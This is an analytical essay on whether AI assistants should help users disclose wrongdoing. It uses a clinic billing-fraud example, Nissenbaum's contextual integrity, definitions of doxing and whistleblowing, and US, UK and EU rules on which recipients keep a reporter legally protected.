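# Should AI assistants help users take sensitive information to the authorities?

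## What users ask for and who is affected

An AI assistant is a system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers a person's requests in ordinary language and may also act for them, for example by filling in a form or sending an email. Some users have come across wrongdoing at work and want to make a disclosure, which means passing the information to a person or body able to act on it. They ask where to take the matter, how to write it up and what to leave out. A report of wrongdoing almost always names somebody and often includes other people's private records. A user who wanted to humiliate a colleague or harass a doctor could give the assistant the same names and records, and might describe their purpose in the same words.

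People already use AI assistants for help with whistleblowing. In Outten & Golden's *Why Whistleblowers Should be Wary of AI* (2026), a partner at the US law firm says a growing share of clients write everything with AI, from their first email to case summaries. *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots* (Halgand-Mishra, 2026) reports that several whistleblowers came to The Signals Network, the support organisation Halgand-Mishra runs, because ChatGPT had recommended it. This demand is understandable because few people know the rules. Of the 1,018 people covered by Ombudsman New Zealand's *Protected disclosure survey report* (2026), 30% had heard of the country's whistleblower statute and 11% said they knew at least a fair amount about it. To find out, 82% said they would search online. They can now ask an assistant instead and attach the documents.

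### The clinic case

Suppose a billing clerk at a private clinic has a spreadsheet of 400 insurance claims, with patients' names and diagnoses. The claims suggest, but don't prove, that a named doctor billed a public insurer for visits that never happened. The clerk was not in the consulting room, and a coding error or a batch of telephone appointments might explain some of the entries. The clerk asks an AI assistant for help.

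The clerk has five options. Calling the clinic's own hotline would alert the doctor's employer, which can check the appointment book but has also benefited from the money. The insurer paid the claims, and its fraud office can compare them with its own records. A lawyer could advise the clerk before anyone else hears of the matter. A journalist could investigate and publish. The clerk could also write a public post without anyone's agreement, which anyone could read, including people with no role in dealing with the matter.

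### Five requests

"Help me report this" can mean finding the right recipient, drafting the report, removing names from it, looking up facts about the person reported, or sending it. Users don't distinguish between these tasks, and an assistant that also fails to will either refuse harmless requests along with risky ones or grant them all.

Users need to share the least information when they ask where to report. The clerk can ask who investigates false claims against a public insurer without naming the doctor or any patients. But a careless answer can do lasting damage, because legal protection often depends on whom the reporter told, as Encode's *Whistleblower Protections* explains. In the New Zealand survey, 38% said they would most likely report to their manager, and 16% to the Ombudsman, an independent official who handles complaints about public bodies. Users may also need to ask more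 than once. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that half of the whistleblowers in their sample first went to someone inside the organisation, while at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. The clerk may therefore first consult an assistant after the hotline has failed to answer.

Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* acknowledges that drafting help is valuable to people who struggle to put a grievance into words, and that clearer complaints help agencies too. It also warns of irrelevant law and errors, and recommends asking people to say what happened in their own words. CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, a law firm's guidance for organisations that receive them, describes multi-page submissions that cite nonexistent legislation, and legal threats that put the reader on the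 defensive before anyone has looked at the facts. The clerk therefore needs only a page that sets out which claims look wrong, over what period, and how the clerk came to see them. If the assistant changes "suggests" to "proves", it will harm the doctor by making the report more forceful than the evidence supports.

Helping a user remove names from a file reduces the amount of personal information that gets shared. The clerk might want to show a lawyer the billing pattern without revealing whose diagnoses they are. An assistant that refuses because the file contains medical data works against the patients' privacy. Uploading the file does share it with the assistant's provider, however, and the clerk should know that beforehand.

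Looking up the doctor adds personal information that was not in the spreadsheet. Some of it is relevant to the report, such as whether the doctor holds a licence or which clinic they worked at on the relevant dates. The doctor's home address and their children's school do not help an insurer check a claim. An honest reporter and a stalker are hardest to tell apart by the request alone in lookups like this, and the purpose of each fact matters more than the topic.

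Users may also ask the assistant to send the report. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 cases that fraud examiners had investigated, whistleblowers who used a formal reporting channel chose a web form in 46% of cases, email in 34% and the telephone in 23%. An assistant that can operate a browser could deliver most such tips itself. It could also send the whole spreadsheet to the wrong address, and nobody could undo the disclosure of 400 diagnoses. In these cases the assistant acts on the clerk's instruction. Whether it should report the doctor on its own initiative is a separate question.

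### Who stands to lose

An assistant can go wrong by refusing to help with a report that deserves help, by helping with a malicious accusation, or by helping a user send an honest report to the wrong place with too much information in it.

A wrong refusal most obviously hurts the reporter, here the clerk. Some reporters will give up. Others will post publicly, which is the only one of the five routes that requires no advice and probably the worst for the patients. But bad help can also hurt the clerk, because reporting is dangerous. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) covers 75,495 employees in 42 countries. In the median country, 46% of those who reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation for it. Ombudsman New Zealand found that 56% of the 87 respondents who had made a protected disclosure (one that the law shields from reprisal) had problems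 as a result. Beri and Baker put the share who suffered retaliation at 57% to 67%, but they drew their cases from lists of famous whistleblowers, which they say biases the sample.

Those figures use different definitions, and the two surveys rely on the reporters' own accounts. A fair estimate is that about half of people who report are treated badly in some way, if coldness is included. Dismissal is less common. The New Zealand survey's headline figure of 29% for lost jobs covers only the 48 people who had problems, so it amounts to about 16% of everyone who disclosed. Beri and Baker count unjust termination in 20% to 30% of their cases. The timing makes matters worse. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative says its earlier research shows that the first reprisals come within three weeks of a report, while legal professionals cited in the Whistleblowing International Network's *Needs Analysis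 Report* say remedies come long after the damage.

Halgand-Mishra tells whistleblowers to avoid chatbots altogether, because companies store the conversations and courts can order the companies to hand them over. This is a serious argument for a whistleblower who has not yet typed anything. It gives less guidance to an assistant that has already received the clerk's question, since refusing to answer does not erase what the clerk wrote. The assistant can still warn the clerk about these risks before the clerk sends the spreadsheet.

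If the accusation is false and the assistant helps to spread it, the reported doctor may face suspension, an investigation and damage to their reputation that lasts after the investigation ends. Wrongly refusing to help can also hurt an innocent doctor, if the clerk then goes to an audience that will never find the coding error instead of a fraud office that would have. It is hard to say how often reports harm innocent people. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of the aftermath of reports and found that 31 looked only from the whistleblower's side. Two examined the position of the "wrongdoer", a word that assumes the report was right. This imbalance matters when weighing harms, because only the reporter's losses have been expressed as percentages.

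The 400 patients are bystanders, people who appear in the material but are not accused of anything, and nobody has consulted them. A careless disclosure could expose their diagnoses to strangers. If nobody reports the billing, visits that never took place may stay in their medical histories.

A wrong refusal deprives recipients of a tip, and investigators depend on tips. ACFE found that tips exposed 43% of frauds, nearly three times the share exposed by internal audit, the next most common route, and that employees supplied 55% of those tips. These were frauds against the organisation itself, however, while the clinic may have gained from the doctor's billing. The US False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money, offers a closer comparison. The US Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed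 $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that whistleblowers filed 1,297 such suits in the year to September 2025 and the government opened 401 investigations. Whistleblower suits, including ones from earlier years, accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments, and health care matters accounted for more than $5.7 billion.

The money figures overstate what the government has collected. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) notes that they include judgments under appeal, among them one of $1.6 billion against Janssen Pharmaceuticals, from which the government has yet to collect anything. The appeals do not affect the number of suits. Reports can also have value that is not measured in money. Inside Government's *Chief Ombudsman releases Health NZ whistle-blower final opinion* (2026) describes a New Zealand hospital worker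 who told the Ombudsman that the hospital had for years failed to run child safety checks, including police vetting, on contractors. The public health service then strengthened its checks nationwide.

Indiscriminate help also harms the people who receive reports. *From whistleblower to threat actor* (2026), by the risk consultancy S-RM, describes a wave of long, vague and spurious reports to company hotlines, written with chatbots. It also describes honest reports that chatbots have padded with legal language. A fraud office that spends time on these has less left for clear, credible reports.

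The two businesses behind the assistant are also affected. One is the operator, which deploys the assistant to staff or customers and sets its instructions. If the clerk uses a tool that the clinic provides for billing work, the clinic is the operator. It employs both the clerk and the doctor, may be able to read the conversation, and has reasons to prefer that the insurer not find out. It also has reasons to want the report. The typical fraud in ACFE's study ran for 12 months before anyone detected it, and an honest clinic loses an early warning if the assistant turns the clerk away. If the assistant helps the clerk paste patient records into an outside website, the clinic will be accountable to the patients.

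The developer, which trains the underlying model, can lose users' trust by making the model too restrictive or too permissive, and its choices affect every user at once. A model that refuses whenever a medical record appears will turn away nearly everyone who reports health care fraud, but harassers can exploit one that helps anyone who mentions whistleblowing.

### Rules built for other problems

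Whistleblower law mainly governs how an employer may treat someone who has reported wrongdoing. Encode describes it as a patchwork that covers some kinds of wrongdoing and some disclosures but not others. The clerk can use it to see which recipients are safer, but legislators did not write it to settle whether a third party should help with the draft. Source protection is the set of legal rules and professional habits that let journalists keep their sources secret, so that people will keep talking to the press. It does not help a clerk who has not yet chosen between a journalist and the insurer. A privacy classifier is software that labels text as containing personal information, or a request as a privacy violation. Engineers built such tools largely to find names, numbers and addresses in more text than anyone could read, so that an organisation could remove them or keep them from leaking.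 A classifier run on the clerk's spreadsheet alone will give the same result whether the file is going to the insurer's fraud office or to a public forum, because the names and diagnoses are the same.

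## The difference between disclosure and exposure

The clerk makes a disclosure by sending the spreadsheet to the insurer's fraud office, where investigators can act on it. Posting it online exposes the doctor and the patients, because people with no proper role in dealing with the information can then see it. The post can also be a disclosure, since an investigator may read it along with the patients' neighbours and employers.

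### What counts as whistleblowing

Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985) defines whistleblowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to someone who may be able to do something about them. Later writers still quote this definition.

Each part of the definition excludes something. A patient who reports a false bill is a complainant rather than a whistleblower, because patients are not members of the clinic. A whistleblower also lacks the authority to stop the practice, so the clinic's owner, who could correct the claims, is excluded. An auditor whose job includes reporting misconduct still counts as a whistleblower. The practice must be illegitimate, meaning that the organisation's members or society don't accept it as something an organisation may do. A clerk who complains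 that the clinic has bought bad software is therefore not whistleblowing. Miceli, Near and Dworkin, quoted in Ananian-Welsh et al. (2021), likewise exclude conduct that the observer finds merely misguided or stupid.

Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argued for a narrower definition with six elements: an act of disclosure, an actor, a subject, a target, a recipient and an outcome. Jubb treats whistleblowing as a public accusation that requires disloyalty to the organisation. The person must freely choose to tell an outsider, but their motive does not matter. A clerk who calls the clinic's own hotline is therefore not a whistleblower under Jubb's definition, but could be under Near and Miceli's, which allows for internal reports.

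The wider reading suits an assistant better. *Whistleblowing: a broad definition and some issues for Australia* points out that the vast majority of whistleblowers at first expected that telling someone inside the organisation would fix the problem. The hotline report also names the same doctor as the later letter to the insurer, so the assistant faces much the same problem with each.

Neither definition limits how much the whistleblower reveals or who else sees it. A clerk who posts all 400 diagnoses online still meets both definitions if the post reaches someone able to act. Calling the clerk a whistleblower therefore doesn't settle whether the clerk has wronged the patients.

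### Leaks, doxing, gossip and grievances

Leaking means passing confidential information to an outsider without permission, whether or not the information reveals wrongdoing. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, treat Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency as whistleblowing, but they note that other leaks only benefit outsiders or work against the public. A clerk who sells the clinic's expansion plans to a competitor is leaking but not whistleblowing, while a clerk who calls the hotline is whistleblowing but not leaking. The difference has legal consequences, and *Leaks, legislation and freedom of speech* highlights one of them, the protection of the person who discloses.

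Doxing is closer to what an assistant should worry about. Douglas (2016), in *Doxing*, defines it as a third party's deliberate release of someone's personal information on the internet, often to humiliate or frighten them. Douglas divides it according to what the target loses:

- *Deanonymising* doxing takes away anonymity, for example by attaching a legal name to a pseudonym.
- *Targeting* doxing takes away obscurity by revealing where someone can be found.
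- *Delegitimising* doxing attacks credibility with private material.

A public post that accuses the doctor and attaches the claims would be delegitimising. Adding the doctor's home address would make it targeting as well. Douglas thinks delegitimising can be justified when it reveals wrongdoing that matters to the public and releases only what is needed to show it, and compares such cases to whistleblowing. Douglas considers targeting unjustifiable because it deliberately raises the risk of physical harm.

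Legislators have defined doxing more narrowly. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 195/10* requires that the publisher intend the information to be used to harm or harass, and know or recklessly disregard that death, injury or stalking is reasonably likely. It would not cover an honest clerk who carelessly posted the spreadsheet. The patients would still lose their privacy, so an assistant that guarded only against doxing in the legal sense would fail to protect them.

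Douglas follows the philosopher Sissela Bok in defining gossip as informal talk about people who are absent. Gossip passes on claims about a person, while doxing supplies documents that others can verify. If the clerk tells a friend over lunch that the doctor pads the bills, that is gossip. If the clerk forwards the spreadsheet to make the story convincing, the friend gets evidence they can't use, along with 400 diagnoses they should never have seen.

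A personal grievance concerns the worker's own treatment. Under UK law, a disclosure counts as whistleblowing only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest. The British government's guide *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* explains that this generally means the wrongdoing affects other people too. According to Serjeants' Inn's *Whistleblowing* (2017), Parliament added this requirement because almost any complaint about an employment contract could otherwise have become a whistleblowing claim.

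A personal grievance and a disclosure can still overlap. Sanders (2017), in *Whistleblowing*, reports a Court of Appeal decision that a disclosure in the worker's private interest can also be in the public interest. If the clinic cut the clerk's hours after the clerk questioned the claims, the clerk has both a grievance and a disclosure to make. An assistant would be wrong to dismiss the disclosure because the clerk is angry about the lost hours.

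### Privacy as appropriate flow

These definitions classify what the reporter does. An assistant also needs an account of privacy to judge what happens to the people in the file. The most useful one here is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech presented to legal scholars in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Its central claim is that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from.

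Privacy in this sense means that information flows appropriately, not that it stays secret. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, points out that clients expect lawyers to share their qualifications and that tax authorities require people to reveal their earnings. Nobody gives up any privacy in these cases, because the flows are appropriate. But a friend who tells others about someone's troubled marriage violates that person's privacy, even if the information is true and nobody stole it.

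A norm about information has five parameters:

1. the *sender*, who passes the information on;
2. the *subject*, whom it is about;
3. the *recipient*, who gets it;
4. the *type of information*, such as a diagnosis or a salary;
5. the *terms* on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

The terms may be that the subject consents, that the recipient keeps the information in confidence, or that a judge has issued a warrant. Nissenbaum holds that an assessment must specify all five. Court records show why, because once a paper court file is on a website, a stranger on another continent can read what once required a trip to the courthouse. A defender of online publication who insists that "public is public" because the file's contents are the same overlooks this change.

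### The same file, sent twice

Suppose the clerk attaches the spreadsheet to this note: "I believe some of these visits by Dr A never took place. I was not in the room, and coding errors may explain some of them." The clerk could send the same note and spreadsheet to the fraud office or publish them online.

| Parameter | Insurer's fraud office | Public post |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A billing clerk who handles the claims at work | The same clerk |
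| Subjects | The doctor and 400 patients | The same people |
| Type of information | Names, diagnoses, billing entries and a suspicion of fraud | The same information |
| Recipient | Investigators who can compare the claims with the insurer's records | Anyone, including the patients' employers and neighbours |
| Terms | In confidence, for checking these claims | None: readers can copy the file and use it for anything |

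Only the last two rows differ, with opposite results for the patients. The insurer already holds most of what the file contains about them, because the clinic submitted those claims to get paid. The fraud office mainly learns that someone suspects the doctor, and its staff's job is to find out whether that suspicion is right. If the explanation is a coding error, they can discover that before many people have heard the doctor's name. Nearly everything in the public post is new to nearly every reader, and none of them can look up the appointments.

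The comparison also shows that naming the receiving organisation isn't enough. The insurer could, for instance, use the diagnoses in the clerk's file to challenge patients' entitlement to treatment. The recipient would be the same, but the patients would have good reason to object. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add a sixth parameter for the use of the information, and that she is increasingly persuaded. The existing five parameters can also cover this if the terms always state the permitted use, as they do in the table.

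### Why the text alone cannot settle the matter

The clinic case suggests a general argument about how an assistant should judge a request:

1. The harm of naming someone depends mainly on who receives the name and on what terms.
2. The text alone does not fix the recipient or the terms.
3. So a rule that looks only at the text cannot separate disclosure from exposure.

The conclusion follows from a weaker claim than the first premise. A rule that takes only the text as input must give the same answer whenever the text is the same, so a single pair like the one in the table shows that no such rule gets every case right. The word "mainly" matters for how often the rule fails. Suppose 100 users upload the same file with the same request, and 90 of them mean to write to a fraud office. A text-only rule that helps everyone makes 10 mistakes, and one that refuses everyone makes 90. Reading the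 file more carefully cannot get the number below 10, because all 100 files are identical.

#### Dangerous content

The first premise looks weakest where information is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as a list of police informants or the new address of someone hiding from a violent partner. Kumar and Santoro discuss a version of this worry from Rahul Sagar, a critic of leaking, who argues that leaks of classified material can reveal intelligence sources and put lives at risk, and that leakers rarely know enough about the context to foresee the consequences. Kumar and Santoro answer that every choice under uncertainty has this defect, and that someone with evidence of a crime or a gross violation of rights may still have sufficient reason to disclose it. Their reply is fair for such evidence, but it does little to justify disclosing a list of informants' names, which someone reporting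 a crime will seldom need to show that it took place.

Even an address has some proper recipients, such as a police officer assigned to protect the person who lives there. Who receives it and on what terms still matter, but the content alone justifies great caution because so few recipients are suitable and a mistake can end so badly. An assistant can reasonably keep a strict rule for this small class of information. A doctor's name next to a list of doubtful claims is different, because a fraud office, a medical regulator and a lawyer could all have good reason to read it. Most reports of wrongdoing at work resemble the doctor's case.

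An official recipient does not guarantee safety either. Douglas describes "swatting", in which a caller attacks someone with a hoax report that sends armed police to their home.

#### Recipients that leak

Someone who receives information in confidence may also fail to keep it confidential. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson et al., 2020) reviews cases of whistleblowing and models them as a game between the whistleblower and the people with power over them. In the model, a journalist who checks the facts with the accused may give them time to suppress the story, and a journalist who knows the source's name may be pressured to reveal it. The paper also observes that internal complaints typically end up with human resources, which exists to protect the company.

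The paper does not measure how often recipients leak, so the clerk cannot use it to work out which of the five routes is safest. It does show that the value of a promise of confidentiality depends on who makes it. This complicates the first premise but does not refute it, because the chance of a leak also depends on the recipient. Sending the file to a fraud office that might leak it is still much safer for the patients than posting it publicly. The risk of a leak also gives the clerk a reason to send the fraud office claim numbers instead of diagnoses, if the claim numbers are enough for the investigators.

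#### Clues in the text

One objection to the second premise is that readers can often tell from a text where it is going. A letter that opens with the name of a fraud unit and lists claim numbers probably isn't meant for social media, while a draft that urges readers to "make him famous" probably is. Douglas's example of the Nuremberg Files strengthens the objection, because anyone reading that website could have seen that it promoted harassment. The site listed US doctors who performed abortions, with personal details about them and their families. Some of the information, such as clinic addresses, was already public, and in Douglas's view the site became targeting doxing partly because it presented the material in a way that promoted harassment.

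An assistant should use such clues, and a good text-only rule would catch the Nuremberg Files. But the clues are only evidence about the destination. The clerk could address a letter to the fraud unit and then post a copy, and the note about Dr A contains no clue at all. People have the same difficulty when they judge privacy. Nissenbaum cites two large studies she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which participants judged short scenarios that varied the parameters. Participants paid attention to all five, and when a description left some out, different people could read it in different ways. A classifier that labels the bare spreadsheet also has to guess, although how well models do when they are given the context is a separate question.

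#### Users who lie

The most awkward objection for an assistant is that a user can lie about the recipient. The assistant usually knows who the recipient is only from what the user types, so a harasser can claim to be writing to the insurer. The argument then seems to replace a rule that ignores the recipient with one that anybody can evade by lying.

The lie often gains the harasser little, however. If the assistant writes for the recipient the user has named, the harasser gets a dry page of dates and claim numbers that also states any doubts. That page is little use for humiliating anyone, and the harasser could have written something nastier without help. When the assistant sends the report itself, it can also check that the address belongs to the insurer, so it doesn't have to rely on the user's word about where the file is going.

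The law can also hold the liar partly responsible. Illinois's doxing statute, *Public Act 103-0439*, exempts people who share personal information in connection with reporting conduct "reasonably believed to be unlawful". A harasser who invented the report has no such belief and cannot use the exemption. That may help the doctor in court afterwards, but it doesn't prevent the harm.

A user has the most to gain from lying about who will receive information when the fact requested is as useful to a stalker as to an investigator. A home address is such a fact, and presenting it soberly doesn't make it less useful to a stalker. The assistant should therefore give a clerk's account of the recipient a good deal of weight when the clerk wants help wording a report about a doctor, but very little when the clerk asks where the doctor lives.

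### When the norms protect the wrongdoer

Contextual integrity depends on existing norms for sharing information, and those norms may suit the people doing wrong. The clinic may have an unwritten rule that billing matters stay in the office. Near and Miceli note that conduct which looks illegitimate to a whistleblower can seem correct to the group that runs the organisation. Jubb's definition of whistleblowing includes disloyalty. If privacy means following the local norms, the clinic could describe almost any report to an outsider as a privacy violation.

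Nissenbaum anticipates this objection. She accepts that her theory is conservative because it presumes in favour of established norms, but the presumption can be overturned. When a flow of information breaks a norm, she makes three further comparisons: whose interests the flow serves and harms, how it affects ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom of speech, and how well it serves the purposes of the setting, which in health care include curing disease and relieving pain. Her example is that health officials may need information about a contagious patient even if the patient would prefer to keep it private.

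In the clinic's case, these comparisons count against the rule of silence. The rule serves the doctor and perhaps the clinic at the expense of a public insurer, and it leaves invented visits in patients' medical histories, which could mislead whoever treats those patients next. The same comparisons support keeping the diagnoses confidential. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, and a public post would give patients reason for that fear. So under the theory, the clerk may break the clinic's norm of silence but must still follow the norm of patient confidentiality.

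Her defence of the starting presumption is weaker. She regards established norms as settled compromises between different interests and concedes that critics may call this naive, because powerful people favour the practices that become established. She responds with the hope that careful evaluation will reveal "the tyranny of convention" where it exists.

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis (2025) argues that evaluations under contextual integrity leave so much to judgement that, if courts adopted the theory, even neutral judges would tend over time to side with companies, which can afford better arguments than the individuals they face. Diamantis draws on earlier critics, including James Rule, who thinks conscientious analysts could reach different conclusions from the same facts. This is a prediction about lawsuits over corporate data, and Diamantis does not claim that any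 rival theory would do better. The worry also applies to the clinic if it is the assistant's operator, because it can then write its preferred norm into the assistant's instructions, which the clerk cannot do.

How much this matters depends on the recipient. Telling an insurer about suspected false claims is a well-established practice, so when the clerk writes to the fraud office, the clinic can't claim that all existing norms are on its side. A journalist is a harder case because reasonable people disagree about when the press should have a role in handling an unproven accusation. The assistant can use the five parameters to identify exactly where they disagree, but not to determine who is right.

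## Which recipients the law protects

The theory of contextual integrity does not settle whether a journalist should have a role in handling the clerk's suspicion. Legislators have answered the narrower question of whom an employee can tell without losing legal protection. Their answers vary so much that an employee who writes to a newspaper can keep their rights under one law but lose any claim for wrongful dismissal under another.

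The law can protect a reporter in two ways, and a reporter can easily have one protection without the other. Anti-retaliation laws give the reporter a claim against an employer who punishes them. Immunities stop others from suing or prosecuting the reporter for handing over confidential documents.

Writing to someone a statute doesn't list is not necessarily illegal, and it may be the right thing to do. An assistant that refused to draft a letter to a newspaper because no statute protected it would be mistaking a lack of protection under employment law for a prohibition. But the user needs to know about that lack of protection before sending the letter.

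### The United States

The United States has no general whistleblower statute. Congress has legislated one sector at a time, often after a scandal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to the collapse of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act to the 2008 financial crisis. Each statute has its own rules about recipients.

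#### Federal employees and secrets

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). It protects disclosures to an unusually wide range of recipients, because it covers "any disclosure" of the kinds of wrongdoing it lists. In 2003, Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that his agency planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save on hotels. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that he kept the Act's protection even though he had gone to the press, because only a regulation, not a statute, prohibited the disclosure.

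Employees may disclose secret material to fewer recipients. Under the statutory text on govinfo, the general rule excludes anything that a law specifically prohibits disclosing or that an executive order keeps secret for defence or foreign affairs. An employee can still take such material to an agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, or to the Special Counsel, an independent official who investigates reprisals against civil servants.

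Intelligence agency staff fall outside the Act. A separate 1998 law lets them bring an "urgent concern" to their inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If the concern isn't forwarded, the employee can approach the committees directly, but only after notifying the inspector general and getting instructions on how to do so securely. Someone who gives classified information to the wrong recipient risks prosecution as well as dismissal.

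#### Listed companies

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities, mail, wire or bank fraud. The text in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* lists three kinds of recipient:

- a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- a member or committee of Congress;
- a supervisor, or someone else working for the employer who has authority to investigate misconduct.

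The press is not among the recipients listed in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the Act did not protect two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper. An employee who faces retaliation for reporting to a listed recipient has 180 days to file a complaint with the Department of Labor.

Dodd-Frank offers employees more than Sarbanes-Oxley does, since they usually have six years to sue and can receive double back pay if they win. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, sued under Dodd-Frank after the company fired him in 2014. According to the Free Speech Center's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, he had reported possible securities violations to senior management but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and he had not filed a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint within the 180-day limit. Sarbanes-Oxley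 covers reports to management, but the US Supreme Court held unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

His mistake was easy to make. An SEC rule from 2011 had extended the protection to employees who reported only internally, and the federal government took Somers's side in the Supreme Court. Appeals courts had disagreed for years, as the National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Dodd-Frank Act Whistleblower Protections* explains. In 2014 a careful lawyer relying on the SEC's rule could have told Somers he was covered. A model's training text from that period would contain plenty of support for the same answer, which is now wrong. Today an employee who wants Dodd-Frank's protection has to report to the SEC in writing before the employer retaliates, though they can tell their manager as well.

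#### Fraud on public money

Under the False Claims Act, a private person can take the report to a federal court by filing a complaint under seal, so neither the public nor the accused can see it. The person also gives the Department of Justice a copy and a written account of nearly all the important evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and judges often extend it while the department decides whether to take over the case.

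If the news media have already carried substantially the same allegations, the court will usually dismiss such a suit unless the person who filed it is an "original source" with knowledge of their own. Only the first person to file can bring a given claim. Someone who talks about the suit while it is under seal also risks having it dismissed, although the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Rigsby* (2016) that dismissal is not automatic.

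The Act can protect people from retaliation even if they never file a suit. It covers lawful steps towards a suit and "other efforts to stop" violations, and courts have applied it to complaints inside a company. An employee who calls the company hotline about false Medicare claims can therefore have a retaliation case.

#### Confidential documents

Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code gives immunity from trade-secret law to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers disclosures in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public.

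The federal health-privacy rules that cover patient records include an exception for whistleblowers, at 45 CFR 164.502(j). It applies to an employee who believes in good faith that their clinic has acted unlawfully, breached professional standards or endangered someone. The employee may disclose patient information to a health oversight agency or public health authority with power to investigate, to an accreditation body if the report concerns professional failings, or to a lawyer they have hired to explain their options. A contractor that runs a public insurance programme for the government can also qualify as a recipient, but a private insurer acting for itself does not, even if the clinic defrauded it.

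Formally, this exception protects the clinic, because the employee's disclosure does not put the clinic in breach of the privacy rules. It does not stop the clinic from firing the employee. To be protected from firing, the employee also needs an anti-retaliation law that covers the same recipient.

### The United Kingdom

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers most workers in Great Britain, in every sector. It protects reports about crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety, damage to the environment, miscarriages of justice and attempts to conceal any of these. The worker must meet the public-interest requirement and reasonably believe that the information tends to show at least one of these. The conditions for protection become stricter the further the recipient is from the employer.

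A worker can tell a lawyer while seeking legal advice, and can tell the employer without meeting any extra condition. A worker who tells a *prescribed person*, usually a regulator on an official list, must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within that regulator's remit and that the information and any allegation in it are substantially true. Because the belief need only be reasonable, a worker who makes an understandable mistake about the remit keeps the protection, whereas Somers lost his under Dodd-Frank however reasonable his mistake was.

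The conditions are much stricter for anyone else, including journalists, the police in most cases, and a private insurer. The worker must believe the allegation is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. They must also have a reason for going outside, which can be any of these:

- they have already told the employer or a prescribed person much the same thing;
- they reasonably expect the employer to punish them for using those routes;
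- no prescribed person covers the matter, and they reasonably expect the employer to hide or destroy evidence.

Even then, the disclosure has to be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal considers who received it, how serious the wrongdoing was, and whether the disclosure breached a duty of confidence that the employer owed to someone else, such as a patient. For "exceptionally serious" failures, the Act waives the list of reasons but still requires the disclosure to be reasonable.

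The Act voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. But a disclosure does not qualify for protection if making it is a criminal offence, as it may be under the Official Secrets Act.

### The European Union

Directive 2019/1937 requires each member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including public procurement, financial services, product safety and data protection. It covers employees, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff. To be protected, they must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that it fell within the Directive's scope.

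The Directive has three routes. Internal reporting uses the organisation's own channel, which most employers with at least 50 workers must have. External reporting goes to an authority that the member state has designated. Member states must encourage people to report internally first where that would work and is safe, but a reporter who goes straight to the authority keeps full protection.

The law protects public disclosure, which includes most disclosures to the press, if the reporter has already told the authority and has seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in complicated cases. It also protects reporters who go public at once if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer, or that reporting to it would bring retaliation. Someone who fails these conditions may still have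 a case under human-rights law, where the European Court of Human Rights weighs each disclosure on its facts.

The Directive also protects people who report a breach from liability for breaking a confidentiality clause, if they reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. But it leaves national rules on classified information and medical confidentiality in place, so it does not by itself entitle anyone to hand over patients' diagnoses.

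### What a wrong choice costs

The table gives the main rules. Most rows also require a reasonable belief that the wrongdoing took place.

| Recipient | Conditions | What the law protects | What a wrong choice loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor or company investigator (US, Sarbanes-Oxley) | Listed company; suspected fraud of a kind the Act names | The reporter's job and back pay | The claim, if the reporter goes only to the press |
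| SEC (US, Dodd-Frank) | Written report before any retaliation | The reporter's job and double back pay | Double back pay and years of extra time, if the reporter tells only a manager |
| Federal court, under seal (US, False Claims Act) | Fraud on federal money; evidence to the Department of Justice | A share of the money recovered | The suit and the reward, if publicity or another reporter comes first |
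| Official or lawyer, in confidence (US, trade secrets) | Sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | Immunity from trade-secret claims | The immunity, if the reporter publishes the secret |
| Health oversight agency or reporter's own lawyer (US, patient records) | Good-faith belief in unlawful conduct, poor standards or danger | The clinic's compliance with privacy rules | The exception, if the records go to a journalist or online |
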